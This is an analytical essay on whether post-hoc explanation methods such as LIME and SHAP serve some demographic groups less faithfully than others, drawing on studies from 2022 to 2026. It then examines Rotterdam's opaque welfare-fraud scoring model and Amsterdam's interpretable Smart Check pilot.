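*Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* points out that two runs can give the same applicant different explanations, because the copies are random. LIME also does badly wherever no straight line fits the model. In the example of the classifier with four past patients and a new patient at (½, ½), raising both her features would get her flagged, while raising one and lowering the other would not. These effects cancel among the copies around her, so LIME gives both features a coefficient of zero. If one group has more members in such places, it will get worse explanations.

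### How an average hides a gap

The fidelity of a stand-in model is usually the share of people for whom it reaches the same decision as the original model, whether or not that decision was right. Suppose a bank uses stand-ins to explain 1,000 decisions, and their fidelity is 95% for the 900 applicants in group A and 75% for the 100 in group B. The stand-ins match the bank's model for 855 people in group A and 75 in group B, so overall fidelity is 93%. If the bank published only this figure, it would hide that a quarter of group B got explanations that don't reproduce their own decisions.

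The fidelity gap between the groups is 20 percentage points. Researchers also measure how far the group with the lowest fidelity falls below the average, which is 18 points here. If the group sizes were swapped, the average would be 77% and the shortfall 2 points, but the gap between the groups would still be 20 points.

### Income, bar exams, intensive care and reoffending

Balagopalan, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *The Road to Explainability is Paved with Bias*, used four datasets. They trained a neural network and a logistic regression on each, and treated both as opaque by using only their outputs. LIME and SHAP provided local explanations, which cover one decision at a time. For global explanations, which cover the whole model, they used a sparse decision tree and a generalised additive model (GAM), which adds up one curve per feature. The table shows the fidelity gaps between groups,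 in percentage points, averaged over five runs:

| Prediction | People | Groups | LIME, logistic regression | LIME, neural network | GAM, neural network | Tree, neural network |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Income above $50,000 | 48,842 | sex | 2.4 | 20.6 | 2.4 | 3.4 |
| Passing the bar exam | 20,427 | race (5) | 1.5 | 12.2 | 7.3 | 7.4 |
| Death in intensive care | 21,139 | sex | 1.1 | 1.4 | 2.2 | 2.0 |
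| Reoffending | 6,150 | race (2) | 0.3 | 2.4 | 0.6 | 2.3 |

The differences in fidelity between groups were mostly small for the logistic regression, which a linear model can approximate closely, and large for some of the neural networks. Among the law students, LIME's fidelity for the racial group with the lowest fidelity was 21.4 points below the average. Overall fidelity was still above 85% for every model.

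In their introduction, the researchers report gaps between groups of up to 7%, which understates the 20.6-point gap in their results. The lower figure appears to come from measuring fidelity by AUC, which compares how two models rank people rather than the decisions they produce.

The income data also show that the worst-served group need not be a minority. That group was 6.9 points below the average and 20.6 below the other sex, so it must have made up about two thirds of the people, which in this dataset means it was men.

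An auditor might use the stand-in models to judge whether the original treats groups alike. Balagopalan and colleagues prove how far this can mislead. If the stand-in's output is the original's output plus an error, then averaging over each group and subtracting gives

gap in the stand-in's outputs = gap in the original's outputs + difference in average error

Suppose a bank's model approves 60% of group A and 50% of group B, and the stand-in is right on average about A but overstates B's approvals by 8 points. An auditor who relies on the stand-in will see a gap of 2 points instead of 10. But overestimates and underestimates within a group cancel in its average. On the income data, LIME's average error for the neural network differed by only 0.8 points between men and women, so the stand-ins showed the overall disparity almost correctly even though they misdescribed many individual men.

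### Why SHAP's gap appeared only in shortened lists

SHAP had no fidelity gap between groups on any dataset when the explanation included all the features, because a person's Shapley values and the starting value (the score with no features) always add up to the model's exact score. The explanations may still not be equally informative, as the identical explanations for the two opposite patients showed.

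The guarantee disappears when someone shortens the list. Take two applicants with six features each, a starting value of zero and a bank that refuses anyone who scores above zero:

| | Shares | Total | Total of the first two |
|---|---|---|---|
| Applicant 1 | −0.9, +0.3, +0.1, +0.1, +0.1, +0.1 | −0.2 | −0.6 |
| Applicant 2 | +0.3, +0.3, −0.2, −0.2, −0.2, −0.2 | −0.2 | +0.6 |

The bank approves both applicants. A list of the two largest contributions to the score is consistent with approval for the first applicant, but for the second it looks like an explanation of a refusal. If people whose scores depend on many small contributions are more common in one group, that group will get less faithful lists.

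On the intensive care data, Balagopalan and colleagues found that the gaps for both SHAP and LIME grew as the explanations used fewer features. SHAP had no gap when it used all 49 of the model's features, but patients and doctors are unlikely to want an explanation that long, so this is the version they are least likely to see.

### Which models and methods produce disparities

Dai, Upadhyay and colleagues (2022), in *Fairness via Explanation Quality*, tested six attribution methods on data about German borrowers, students and American defendants. They kept an explanation's five most important features fixed, added a little random noise to the others and recorded how much the prediction changed. A large change means the explanation left out something important. They also tested whether explanations stayed the same for similar people and across repeated runs, and counted how many features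 each one contained.

Of 162 comparisons between groups, 30 (18.5%) were statistically significant. Chance alone would produce about eight at the usual 5% threshold, so the overall pattern is probably real, though any single result could be luck. Integrated Gradients showed a significant difference in 9 of its 27 comparisons, SHAP in 8, a plain gradient in 6, LIME and SmoothGrad (which averages gradients over noisy copies) in 3 each, and MAPLE, another local method, in 1. In the noise test, 7 of the 11 significant differences involved the neural network and 4 involved the logistic regression.

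SHAP did well in one study and badly in the other. These results are compatible because the noise test uses a list of five features, while Balagopalan and colleagues' gap of zero requires the complete list.

Some of the 30 differences may not be faults. Eleven were in the number of features in the explanation, and Dai and colleagues acknowledge that a model may really use more information about one group. Two others came from comparing each explanation's top five features with the largest weights of a logistic regression. A plain gradient ranks the features in the same order as the weights for everyone, so it cannot show a gap between groups in this test. SHAP's shares also depend on how unusual a person's values are, so its ranking can differ from the weights without being wrong.

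### Causes of the gaps

Mhasawade, Rahman and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Disparities in Post Hoc Machine Learning Explanation*, looked for causes by simulating 20,000 people, which let them change one property of the data at a time. They explained a logistic regression and a neural network with LIME, using 1,000 altered copies per person. The largest gaps all occurred with the neural network:

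| Property of the data | Largest fidelity gap (points) |
|---|---|
| A feature's relationship with the outcome differs between groups | 27.6 |
| Training data cover only part of the disadvantaged group's range | 4.5 |
| The disadvantaged group is a small share of the training data | 1.6 |
| The model lacks a feature that affects the outcome | 1.6 |

The first row would apply to a bank if late payments signaled trouble in one group but mostly reflected irregular paydays in another. A neural network can learn both relationships, but a single straight line probably cannot fit its predictions. The logistic regression's gap stayed below 0.6 points even when the relationships differed strongly. But its own accuracy then differed more between the groups, so it was wrong more often about one group even though its explanations were faithful for both.

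Small samples had surprisingly little effect on the gap. When the network had no access to group membership, the gap was 0.19 points whether the disadvantaged group made up 5% or half of the training data. When a relevant feature was omitted, the gap grew with that feature's effect on the outcome, rising from 0.27 to 1.55 points when the effect tripled.

The ranking of causes depends on how strong the researchers made each one, and real data might order them differently. On the income data, with equal numbers of women and men in the training set, they found gaps of 6.7 to 7.8 points for neural networks and 4.6 to 6.3 for logistic regressions. Balagopalan and colleagues had found gaps of 20.6 and 2.4 points, respectively, with the same dataset and explanation method. The fidelity gap evidently depends on the whole set-up, so a bank can't apply a published figure to its own model.

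### Attempted remedies

Balagopalan and colleagues tried to improve LIME with a technique called Just Train Twice, which fits the linear stand-in, gives more weight to the examples it gets wrong, and fits it again. For the neural networks, this narrowed the gap on three of the four datasets, but only the improvement on the income data was statistically significant, and only at a lenient 10% level. Gaps of 1 to 2 points remained.

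For the decision tree, examples from the smaller groups were repeated until all groups were the same size. This made no consistent difference, but it substantially widened the gap for the logistic regression on intensive care data.

They also changed the original models, using a second network to penalise predictions that revealed a person's group. On the law school data, the tree's fidelity gap fell from 7.4 points to 0.8, but the gap measured by AUC rose from 5.8 points to 7.0. Pushing the model further towards equal predictions for all races made it predict that more than 99% of students would pass the bar exam, which made it very easy to explain faithfully but useless for making decisions.

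Removing every feature related to the group had a similar result on these data, because the models then gave all students the same prediction. It worked better on the intensive care data, where using ten features unrelated to sex kept the fidelity gap to at most 0.6 points, though AUC gaps of up to 6.6 points remained for the trees.

Equal fidelity isn't always a sensible target. The bank in the earlier example could close its gap by lowering group A's fidelity from 95% to 75%, which would help nobody. Balagopalan and colleagues suggest that it may be better to choose the explanation method with the highest fidelity for the worst-served group.

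### Studies from 2025 and 2026

Dhaini, Erdogan and colleagues (2025), in *Gender Bias in Explainability*, extended this work to text. They applied six attribution methods to five language models and found significant differences between male and female inputs in 72.4% of 5,040 combinations of model, method, dataset, measure and run. The differences persisted when they trained two of the models from scratch on sentence pairs that differed only in words such as "she" and "he". They conclude that biased training data can't be the only cause.

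The 72.4% is not comparable with the 18.5% from 2022. Dai and colleagues compared five averages per group, while Dhaini and colleagues compared scores for hundreds or thousands of individual texts, which makes even small differences statistically significant. About 55% of the combinations had a considerable effect.

In the balanced sentences, the model's task was to identify gender, so its two possible answers were "female" and "male". Explanations can differ in quality between any two answers, including ones unrelated to gender, such as "cat" and "dog". The reoffending data are closer to a real decision. On those data, two of the four fidelity measures showed differences in 63% of runs, while two newer ones, which fade words out instead of deleting them, showed differences in fewer than 40%. The choice of measure therefore matters about as much as the choice of explanation method.

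Talukdar, Sarwat and Rusert (2026), in *Mitigating Demographic Disparities in Explanation-Human Alignment via Rationale Regularization*, measured the plausibility of explanations rather than their fidelity. They compared the words that attributions highlight in possible hate speech with the words that human annotators marked. They narrowed the differences in agreement between targeted groups by training a model on the annotators' choices while discouraging it from encoding which group a post was about. Stronger discouragement narrowed the differences further but made the classifier slightly less accurate. A plausible explanation matches what people would say but may not match what the model does, and a moderator may find it more convincing than a faithful one.

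*GESD* (2026) proposes a measure of whether explanations are less stable for one group than for others when inputs change slightly. It averages the LIME and SHAP explanations before measuring stability. Averaging should make the explanations more stable, but a bank would be unlikely to send anyone the averaged version.

*The Effect of Enforcing Fairness on Reshaping Explanations in Machine Learning Models* (2025) found that making models fairer changed SHAP's ranking of the features, by different amounts for different racial groups. The explanations did not necessarily get worse, because a fairer model uses its features differently and a faithful explanation should reflect that.

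In *Explanation Fairness in Large Language Models*, Veldanda (2026) had five language models justify the same decision about people with different names, and reports significant disparities on all eight measures. But he tested whether the absolute difference between two texts was above zero, and almost any two texts differ in length or vocabulary. A better test would be whether the text changes more when the new name comes from another group than when it comes from the same group.

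Popoola and Sheppard (2026), in *Fairness of Explanations in Artificial Intelligence (AI)*, try to unite the field in a single framework. Part of it rests on the claim that minorities get worse explanations because they are rare in the training data. As evidence, they wrongly cite a 2020 paper as finding that SHAP and LIME explanations were less faithful and less stable for minority patients. In that paper, *Explainability for fair machine learning*, Begley, Schwedes and colleagues used income and reoffending data, did not test LIME and did not compare fidelity between groups. They developed a way to divide a model's overall disparity among its features, which showed, for example, that marital status contributed heavily to both accuracy and disparity in an income model.

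The claim has little support elsewhere in these studies. The smallest group did not always get the worst explanations, and a group's share of the training data had little effect in the 2024 simulations. Popoola and Sheppard also contradict themselves about another paper. They first present it as a proof that no post-hoc method of a certain kind can reliably tell fair models from unfair ones, but later describe it as a set of specific constructions and not a universal theorem.

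A separate problem is that their definition of fairness requires people who are alike in every relevant respect to get the same distribution of explanations, whatever their group. If a bank's model penalises debt more heavily in one group, faithful explanations will differ between the groups, and an auditor needs to see that difference. The bank could meet the definition by making the explanations equal without changing the model, which would conceal the unequal treatment. According to earlier research that Dai and colleagues review, explanations can also be made to hide a model's reliance on race.

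### From an unfaithful explanation to a worse decision

Dai and colleagues illustrate the danger with a model that wrongly relies on the hospital's name. Its explanations reveal this for men but not for women, so doctors distrust the model's diagnoses of men and accept its mistakes about women. The example assumes that doctors read the explanations, act on them and do better than the model when they overrule it. If their judgement were worse than the model's, the more faithful explanations would harm the men.

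A simple formula shows how much depends on the reader. Let h be the increase in a decision-maker's error rate when an explanation is unfaithful, and suppose it is the same for both groups. Then

gap in decision errors = fidelity gap × h

With the bank's fidelity gap of 20 points and an h of 10%, decisions about group B would be wrong 2 percentage points more often. If h were zero, there would be no difference. If unfaithful explanations led officers to overrule a bad model, h would be negative and group B would benefit.

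Balagopalan and colleagues simulated an officer who admits law students with the help of a model and its explanations. They assumed an average fidelity of 85% and varied how far the fidelity for women and for men could differ from that average. Larger fidelity gaps led to larger gaps in the accuracy of the officer's decisions, and the researchers estimate that unfair explanations could cause over 200 wrong decisions among 60,000 applicants. But they took the officer's response to explanations from experiments on a different task, so the results depend on admissions officers responding in the same way. The researchers say that the simulation needs checking with real users.

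Experiments with people give no single value for h. In *Does Explainable Artificial Intelligence Improve Human Decision-Making?* (2020), seeing explanations did not make participants significantly more accurate than seeing only the model's prediction. That average could combine faithful explanations that helped with unfaithful ones that misled. Balagopalan and colleagues cite an experiment in which explanations made people more likely to trust a model that was clearly wrong.

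*Fairness Explanations Improve Fairness In Human-AI Decision Making* (2026) tested explanations about a model's fairness in simulated parole decisions. Overall accuracy was about 60% with or without the explanations, but the share of parole denials that were correct was 45% when participants decided alone, 53% with the model's help, and significantly higher still with the fairness explanations. So explanations can change who is wrongly denied parole even when overall accuracy stays the same. The experiment did not vary fidelity between groups, which measuring h would require.

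Now suppose the bank's program refuses applicants automatically and prints an explanation in the letter. No officer reads the explanation, so the fidelity gap doesn't affect who gets a loan. If the applicants also ignore their letters, the gap changes nobody's outcome, but the bank has still given a quarter of group B a false account of its decision.

Applicants who act on their letters can lose money and time. Someone in group B might spend a year paying off a debt that had no bearing on her score, then be refused again. Unfaithful explanations are five times as common in her group as in group A, but such losses may not be, because they also depend on how many people in each group follow the advice and can afford to. The bank could check by tracking refused applicants from both groups and counting those who followed the advice and were refused again.

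## Welfare fraud scoring in Rotterdam and Amsterdam

With an interpretable model, the bank's applicants would not receive an unfaithful explanation. Rotterdam and Amsterdam offer a comparison of opaque and interpretable models on similar work. Rotterdam used an opaque model to choose which welfare recipients to re-examine. Amsterdam designed an interpretable one to select new welfare applications for investigation, but abandoned it after a pilot. The cities also differed in whom they scored, which inputs they used and how thoroughly they checked for bias, so the type of model may not explain every difference in the results.

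### Rotterdam's 500 trees

About 30,000 people receive welfare in Rotterdam, and Dutch law requires the city to check periodically that they are still entitled to it. From 2017 to 2021 the city ranked them with a model it had built with the consulting firm Accenture, and each year it investigated roughly the 1,000 highest scorers. The model accounted for 22% of the city's investigations in 2019, according to *Understanding the Affordances and Constraints of Explainable AI in Safety-Critical Contexts* (Buszydlik, Altmeyer and colleagues, 2026). The rest came from sources such as random samples and studies of particular themes.

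The model consisted of boosted decision trees. A decision tree asks yes-or-no questions, such as whether a recipient is under 30, and the answers lead to a number at the end of a branch, called a leaf. Boosting builds the trees one after another, and each new tree learns to correct the errors that the earlier ones still make. The total for a person x is

F(x) = F₀ + ν(h₁(x) + h₂(x) + … + h₅₀₀(x))

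where F₀ is a starting value, the same for everyone, hₜ(x) is the number from tree t, and ν is a small fraction that stops any one tree from changing the result much. A logistic curve, 1/(1 + e^(−F)), turns the total into a risk score between 0 and 1.

If half the people in the training data broke a rule, everyone starts with a score of 0.5. The error is +0.5 for people who broke a rule and −0.5 for those who didn't. If 70% of people under 30 broke a rule, their average error is +0.2, so a first tree that splits on age will raise their scores. Young people who kept all their appointments may now score too high, and the next tree may lower their scores again. By the 500th tree, most of the numbers added to the scores are corrections of earlier corrections.

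In *Suspicion Machines Methodology*, the journalists Braun, Constantaras and colleagues report that each tree had up to nine questions, and therefore up to ten leaves. The model's 500 trees could hold 5,000 leaf values, and each recipient's score used 500 of them, one from each tree. An expert with the model file can recompute any score, as with a kernel SVM. But the effect of being under 30 depends on a person's other answers in every tree that uses age, so no single number or curve describes it.

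The trees used 315 inputs, including age, gender, neighbourhood, marital status, about 20 measures of language, and caseworkers' opinions of a recipient, some about physical appearance. When a caseworker had written a free-text note, the model received only the fact that a note existed, so positive and negative comments counted the same.

### Higher scores for migrants, women and parents

The Dutch investigative newsroom Lighthouse Reports and the magazine WIRED published their investigation of the model in 2023. Rotterdam had given Lighthouse the code and the finished model but refused to release the training data. Instead, it sent charts of each input in a web file, but the file's source code turned out to contain the real records, without names. The city later said this should not have happened.

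Braun and colleagues used the records to run two kinds of test. The first compared the scores of men and women in the original data. The second scored two copies of the data, one with everyone changed to a man and one with everyone changed to a woman, which isolates the effect of gender on the score. They called a person high-risk if the score was in the top tenth.

Language made the largest difference of the three. People were 2.22 times as likely to count as high-risk when everyone's Dutch was set to poor as when it was set to good. The model had no input for ethnicity, but the Netherlands Institute for Human Rights regards selection by language as indirect discrimination on grounds of origin.

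Women were 1.25 times as likely as men to be labelled high-risk when only gender changed. Their average score in the real data was only 0.01 higher than men's, while changing gender alone raised it by almost 0.02, so other characteristics partly offset the effect. Parents' share of the high-risk group was almost 1.7 times their share of the data, but making everyone the parent of one child raised the likelihood of a high-risk label by a factor of only 1.09. Most of the difference for parents therefore came from characteristics associated with parenthood, such as a past relationship.

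These effects add up, and the model's opaque form made it hard to foresee how. Braun and colleagues combined several inputs to build the profile of a migrant mother, and found that she was more than five times as likely as a single Dutch man to be rated high-risk. The model's 315 inputs form 49,455 pairs, and even checking every pair would not test this profile, because it combines more than two inputs.

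The tests show unequal scores, which is a weaker finding than unequal errors. Braun and colleagues did not have the outcomes of the investigations, so they could not tell how often the model wrongly flagged women or men. If one group really broke the rules more often, an accurate model would give it higher scores. They acknowledge this, and also that past investigators may have found more violations in some groups because they investigated those groups more.

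The treatment of young people is harder to defend on those grounds. Age was by far the most important input, and being young raised the score. Yet only 52 people in the training data were under 27, compared with about 880 in a representative sample of the same size.

The model also found few violations despite its complexity. The city's own evaluation found it 50% better than random selection. In a random sample, about 21% of recipients had broken a rule. If the 50% refers to the violations found, about 32 of every 100 people the model selected would have broken a rule, and the other 68 would be re-examined unnecessarily. Margaret Mitchell, an AI ethicist who examined the model's error curve for the journalists, called it "essentially random guessing", which is a little harsh if the city's figure is right.

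### What recipients were told, and why Rotterdam stopped

The city did not tell recipients that a model had selected them. Buszydlik and colleagues add that it is unclear whether the officials who re-examined them knew. A recipient who suspected unfair selection had no way to find out whether there was a score to dispute.

In Gemeente Rotterdam's *Privacywaakhond tikt Rotterdam op de vingers* (2023), a letter to the elected council, city officials argued that income consultants followed the same procedure however a person had been selected. They said nobody had been wrongly branded a fraudster, because a re-examination was a periodic conversation and fraud investigations used no algorithm. But the city trained the model on cases labelled "fraud" and "no fraud". Braun and colleagues report that some selections led to home visits in which investigators counted toothbrushes, and that some people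 lost their benefits over small errors. Even if the procedure is identical, someone who goes through it more often than her neighbour because of her Dutch language skills is still worse off.

Rotterdam stopped using the model in 2021. The city's audit office had warned in *gekleurde technologie* (Rekenkamer Rotterdam, 2021) that inputs such as low literacy could bias the results and that the safeguards were inadequate. The trade union federation FNV (2021) and a civil rights group then called on the council to halt the profiling and help claimants with their paperwork instead. The city said it had changed the inputs four times and still could not remove the bias. Some later accounts, including *Motherhood in the Datafied Welfare State* (van Schie, Candidatu and Huyskes), wrongly date the end to 2023, after the journalists published. In 2023 the city paused work on a successor, and in October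 2025 it proposed revised rules for all its algorithms (Gemeente Rotterdam, 2025).

In *Risicoprofilering heronderzoek bijstandsuitkering*, El Aazani, Dechesne and colleagues (2023), an advisory committee that included two ombudsman's office staff, two academics and an alderman from another city, conclude that the model could not have been explained to recipients. They contrast two letters. One would tell a recipient that a certain number of trees selected her because of her age and another number because of her housing, which gives her nothing to contest. She could contest the other, which would tell her that she was selected because her age is between two limits and she lives in a certain type of household.

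The first letter is even less useful than the committee suggests. Counting trees makes sense for a random forest, because its trees vote. In a boosted model, each tree adds to or subtracts from the score, so the effects of 300 trees that use age could cancel out. The committee advises cities to use simpler methods, such as logistic regression.

### Rudin's argument for interpretable models

Cynthia Rudin, a computer scientist at Duke University, made the general case for this advice in her 2019 paper *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*. Her best-known example is a list of rules for predicting whether a defendant will be arrested again within two years:

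- If the person is male and aged 18 to 20, predict arrest.
- Otherwise, if the person is 21 to 23 and has two or three prior offences, predict arrest.
- Otherwise, if the person has more than three prior offences, predict arrest.
- Otherwise, predict no arrest.

A program learned these rules from the Florida records that ProPublica had used to examine COMPAS. They predict about as well as COMPAS, which can use more than 130 items of information. A 22-year-old with two prior offences can see which rule applies to her and, if one of the offences is somebody else's, whether correcting the record would change her prediction. With 130 items and a secret formula, she might never learn that an entry was wrong or that it affected her score.

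Rudin's objection to post-hoc explanations would apply even to better methods than today's. If a stand-in model always agreed with the original, the bank or court could use the stand-in and discard the original. If it sometimes disagrees, some people receive a false account and can't tell that theirs is false. An institution that uses an opaque model with an explainer also has to check both when a decision looks wrong. The objection about false accounts doesn't apply to exact Shapley values, but they gave the two opposite diabetes patients the same explanation.

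Rudin argues that interpretable models are usually not much worse at prediction than opaque ones when the data are tables of meaningful features. Such data often allow many different models with nearly the same accuracy, and if that set is large and varied, at least one of them is likely to be simple. Finding it can take more computation and more work with experts than training an opaque model, but she expects the search to improve accuracy, because people who can read a model notice faults in the data. She would therefore put the burden of proof on the institution and bar opaque models from high-stakes decisions where an interpretable one performs as well.

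The rule list also shows a limit of the argument. It predicts that every 19-year-old man will be arrested, including those who have never committed an offence. Anyone can see this and object to it, which is an advantage over COMPAS, but the list still classes these men as a risk because of their age and sex.

### Whether readable models are less accurate

The reply to Rudin is that many models may be equally accurate without any of them being simple. The cube of eight patients is a proven example, since no sum of one- and two-feature terms fits it, although a tree that uses all three features classifies every patient correctly. Images and raw text pose a similar difficulty, because a single pixel means little without its neighbours. Small differences in accuracy also matter in a large programme, where one percentage point among 30,000 recipients is 300 people.

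Real tabular data seldom resemble the cube. In *Challenging the Performance-Interpretability Trade-off*, Kruschel, Hambauer and colleagues (2025) compared seven kinds of additive model with seven common alternatives on 20 tabular datasets. Additive models sum one curve per feature and sometimes include terms for pairs of features. The study found no strict trade-off between accuracy and interpretability. Consistent with this, plain logistic regression slightly outperformed both versions of the SVM on Walters's intensive care data.

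Opaque methods continue to improve, however. In *Accurate predictions on small data with a tabular foundation model*, Hollmann, Müller and colleagues (2025) trained a large neural network on artificial tables and found that it outperformed boosted trees on real ones with up to 10,000 rows. Amsterdam's training data were well within that range, while Rotterdam's, with roughly 12,700 people, were somewhat above it. If one set of comparisons shows no trade-off between accuracy and interpretability, that result may not hold for other data or newer methods. The trade-off therefore has to be tested on the data at hand, with both kinds of model tuned equally well.

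Rotterdam is poor evidence for the value of opaque models. If 500 trees and 315 inputs yield 32 violations per 100 people instead of 21, a readable model would not have needed to be very accurate to do better.

### Amsterdam's 15 inputs

Amsterdam started work on its model, Smart Check, in 2019 and followed Rudin's advice on the form of the model, whether or not it had her paper in mind. It chose an explainable boosting machine, which has the form

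log-odds = β₀ + Σ fⱼ(xⱼ) + Σ fⱼₖ(xⱼ, xₖ)

Here β₀ is a constant, each fⱼ is a curve for one feature, and the last sum usually contains a few pair terms. The same logistic curve as in Rotterdam converts the log-odds into a score between 0 and 1.

This model also consists of boosted trees, often thousands of them, but each tree uses only one feature. Training cycles through the features many times, fitting a very small tree to the remaining errors using the applicant's assets, then another using her number of addresses, and so on. Because the trees for assets depend only on assets, they add up to a single stepped curve, and the program can keep the curve and discard the trees. It then finds the few pairs of features whose combination reduces the error most and fits terms for them in the same way. The result resembles the chart of the partial response SVM, but it is not derived from an earlier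 opaque model.

Amsterdam flagged an application for investigation if its score was above 0.56, which corresponds to log-odds of 0.24. Suppose an applicant's record gives the following, with invented numbers:

0.10 (constant) + 0.30 (earlier benefits) + 0.50 (number of addresses) − 0.40 (assets) − 0.10 (the other twelve features) = 0.40

Her score is 0.60 and the model flags her. If one of the addresses is a clerical error and the correct number of addresses contributes only 0.10, the total falls to zero and her score to 0.50, so the model does not flag her. She could work this out herself if she had the curves, whereas the patient with the Shapley values had to ask the clinic to run the model again.

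Amsterdam trained Smart Check on 3,400 past investigations. Its 15 features included earlier benefits, assets, income, housing and the number of registered addresses, but not gender, nationality or age. The developers also tried to avoid stand-ins for these, such as postcodes. The small number of features matters as much for explainability as the model's additive form. With Rotterdam's inputs, the same kind of model would have 315 curves, and Buszydlik and colleagues doubt that a recipient could make sense of even a logistic regression of that size.

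### Bias before the pilot

Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm*, published in June 2025, is based on an eight-month analysis with MIT Technology Review and the newspaper Trouw. The city ran the journalists' tests on its own records and gave them the totals by group. The journalists could therefore see whether human investigators agreed with the model, information that was missing in Rotterdam. The arrangement required some trust, and the city could not reproduce all of its earlier figures exactly.

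The first model gave these results:

| | Dutch citizens | Others |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 34.6% | 53.0% |
| Wrongly flagged, as a share of everyone in the group | 13.7% | 17.7% |
| Wrongly flagged, as a share of those who needed no investigation | 25.9% | 43.9% |
| Share of flags that were wrong | 39.6% | 33.3% |

The model disadvantaged people without Dutch citizenship on the first three measures and Dutch citizens on the last. The city chose the second measure because it wanted to spread the burden of needless investigations evenly across groups. On that measure, people without Dutch citizenship were about 30% worse off, and people with a non-Western nationality were almost twice as likely to be wrongly flagged as those with a Western one.

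The chosen measure is more favourable to the model than it appears. The figures in the table imply that 53% of the Dutch citizens needed no investigation, against 40% of the others. If the city had brought both groups to exactly 14% on this measure, an honest Dutch applicant would still have had a 26% chance of being flagged, and an honest applicant without Dutch citizenship a 35% chance. The second applicant could reasonably object to facing a higher risk because a smaller share of her group is honest. The percentages also depend on investigators' judgements about who needed investigating, which the city admitted were partly subjective.

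The 15 curves showed none of this. They contained no term for nationality, and the difference arose because groups differ in things like addresses and earlier benefits. The developers found the difference by comparing outcomes, as they would have done with Rotterdam's trees.

Amsterdam tried to correct the model's bias against non-Western applicants by giving some training cases more weight than others. Suppose the data contain 100 Western applicants, of whom 40 needed investigation, and 100 non-Western applicants, of whom 60 did. If each of the 40 has a weight of 1.25 and each of the 60 a weight of 0.83, the cases that needed investigation add up to about 50 in both groups. Giving the remaining Western applicants a weight of 0.83 and the remaining non-Western applicants a weight of 1.25 keeps each group's total at about 100. The model is then less likely to treat features that are common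 among non-Western applicants as signs of error. Amsterdam raised and lowered the weights of the same groups of cases, though its actual weights would have been different.

It worked on the data from before the pilot, where the difference between Western and non-Western applicants almost disappeared. But the model became more likely than before to wrongly flag parents compared with other people, and the city had not checked how it treated parents. Lighthouse Reports describes such trade-offs as mathematically guaranteed. That overstates the theorem, which rules out equality on several measures at once when groups differ in their true rates. It doesn't imply that narrowing one gap must always widen another, or that parents in particular would be affected.

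Reweighting also makes the curves harder to interpret, because the shape of the curve for addresses now reflects both the record of past investigations and a correction for nationality. A reader can't separate the two effects by looking at the curve.

### The pilot and its results

In 2023 the city tried the reweighted model on about 1,600 real applications. The journalists say the pilot ran from June to August, while *Researchworthiness*, the Algorithm Register's entry on Smart Check, gives April to July. The model was used only to select which applications should go to the enforcement department. An employee there checked whether the flag made sense, another investigated, and a third person from a different department made the decision.

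The bias returned in the opposite direction. This table shows which group was more likely to be wrongly flagged at each stage:

| | By nationality | By sex |
|---|---|---|
| Caseworkers, before the model | Dutch | Women |
| First model | Non-Dutch, by about 30% | Men, by 14% |
| Reweighted model, earlier applications | Roughly equal | Men, as before |
| Reweighted model, pilot | Dutch | Women, by 22% |

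Nobody has explained the reversal, but some of it may be chance. Suppose the model wrongly flagged 160 of the 1,600 people, and half the applicants were women. A 22% difference would then mean 88 women and 72 men, and a gap at least that large would arise about one time in five even if the model were equally likely to wrongly flag men and women. The pilot's errors also fell on the same groups as the caseworkers' had. City staff decided which flags were wrong, so their judgement may have contributed to the pattern along with the model.

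Smart Check also failed at its main task. The city had expected fewer investigations and a higher proportion of justified ones. In the city's tests before the pilot, the model was 20% more accurate than caseworkers. During the pilot, it flagged more applications than caseworkers had and was no better at identifying those that warranted investigation. Lighthouse Reports notes that the city could no longer compare the model's bias with that of caseworkers, because the model had taken over the first screening. However, the magazine article, republished by the Pulitzer Center as *Inside Amsterdam’s High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025), describes a caseworker reviewing each application alongside the model, which would have allowed such a comparison.

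The model probably flagged too many applicants because more than half of its training cases had needed investigation, while caseworkers used to flag only about 7%. If 7% is also the true share among applicants, and half the training cases were positive, then a score of 0.56 corresponds to a real probability of about 9%, and the threshold was far too low. In an additive model, subtracting about 2.6 from the constant would correct the scores without changing any of the curves. But a wrong constant affects all groups' scores in the same way, so correcting it would not show why the bias had changed direction.

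Staff wanted another year to improve the model. In late November 2023 Rutger Groot Wassink, the alderman responsible, told the council he had decided to stop the project. He later explained that he would have found it hard to justify an algorithm with so much bias. The city estimated the project's cost at about €500,000, plus €35,000 for the consulting firm Deloitte. It had hoped to save €2.4 million a year.

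Applications went back to caseworkers, whose screening had been biased against women and Dutch citizens, according to the city's own analysis. Loek Berkers, a data scientist who had worked on the model, pointed out that returning applications to caseworkers was also a decision. The city promised a report on bias among caseworkers but has postponed it several times.

### What readability contributed

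Amsterdam's model was readable, which made it easier to debate before anyone used it. The Participation Council, a 15-member committee of benefit recipients and their advocates, reviewed the plans from autumn 2021. Its comments led the city to use fewer inputs and to leave out age. A list of 15 inputs is far easier to discuss than Rotterdam's 315, and the curves show whether an input raises or lowers the score. People can also discuss the inputs of an opaque model, and van Schie and colleagues argue that Rotterdam could have foreseen the bias from its categories alone.

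Explainability contributed surprisingly little to the discovery of unfairness. The journalists could analyze Rotterdam's decision trees because they had the model and the records, and they could measure Amsterdam's errors because they had the outcomes. They did not need to read a formula in either city. If Amsterdam had published its model's 15 curves but withheld the outcomes, outsiders would have had a transparent model but could not have known whom it wrongly flagged.

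The Algorithm Register entry was last changed in September 2025, almost two years after the pilot ended. It lists the model as out of use but still describes it as better than staff at judging which applications to investigate and as treating groups more equally on almost all sensitive characteristics. A claimant who read the entry would learn which data the model used but would be misled about how well it worked.

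Buszydlik and colleagues reach a similar view of Rotterdam using a different argument. They list five ways in which the system could go wrong: poor data, misread scores, failure to disclose how people were selected, weak handling of complaints, and repeated selection of the same people. Even a perfect explanation would help mainly with misread scores and complaints. For complaints, they propose advising recipients on how to lower their scores, but when they tried a standard method on the Rotterdam model, it suggested changing up to 70 inputs at once. An interpretable model with fewer inputs would produce better advice, but it would still select the same honest person year after year if her circumstances stayed the same.

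### Whether to score claimants at all

In March 2022, two months before the city tested its first model, the Participation Council called for an end to the experiment. Its main objection concerned citizens' fundamental rights, not readability. It argued that only about 3% of applications were fraudulent, so scoring everyone was disproportionate. At that rate, the 1,600 applications in the pilot would have included about 48 cases of fraud. Openresearch.amsterdam's later notice about the project, *Slimme Check* (2024), credits the council with valuable input but does not mention its call to stop the project.

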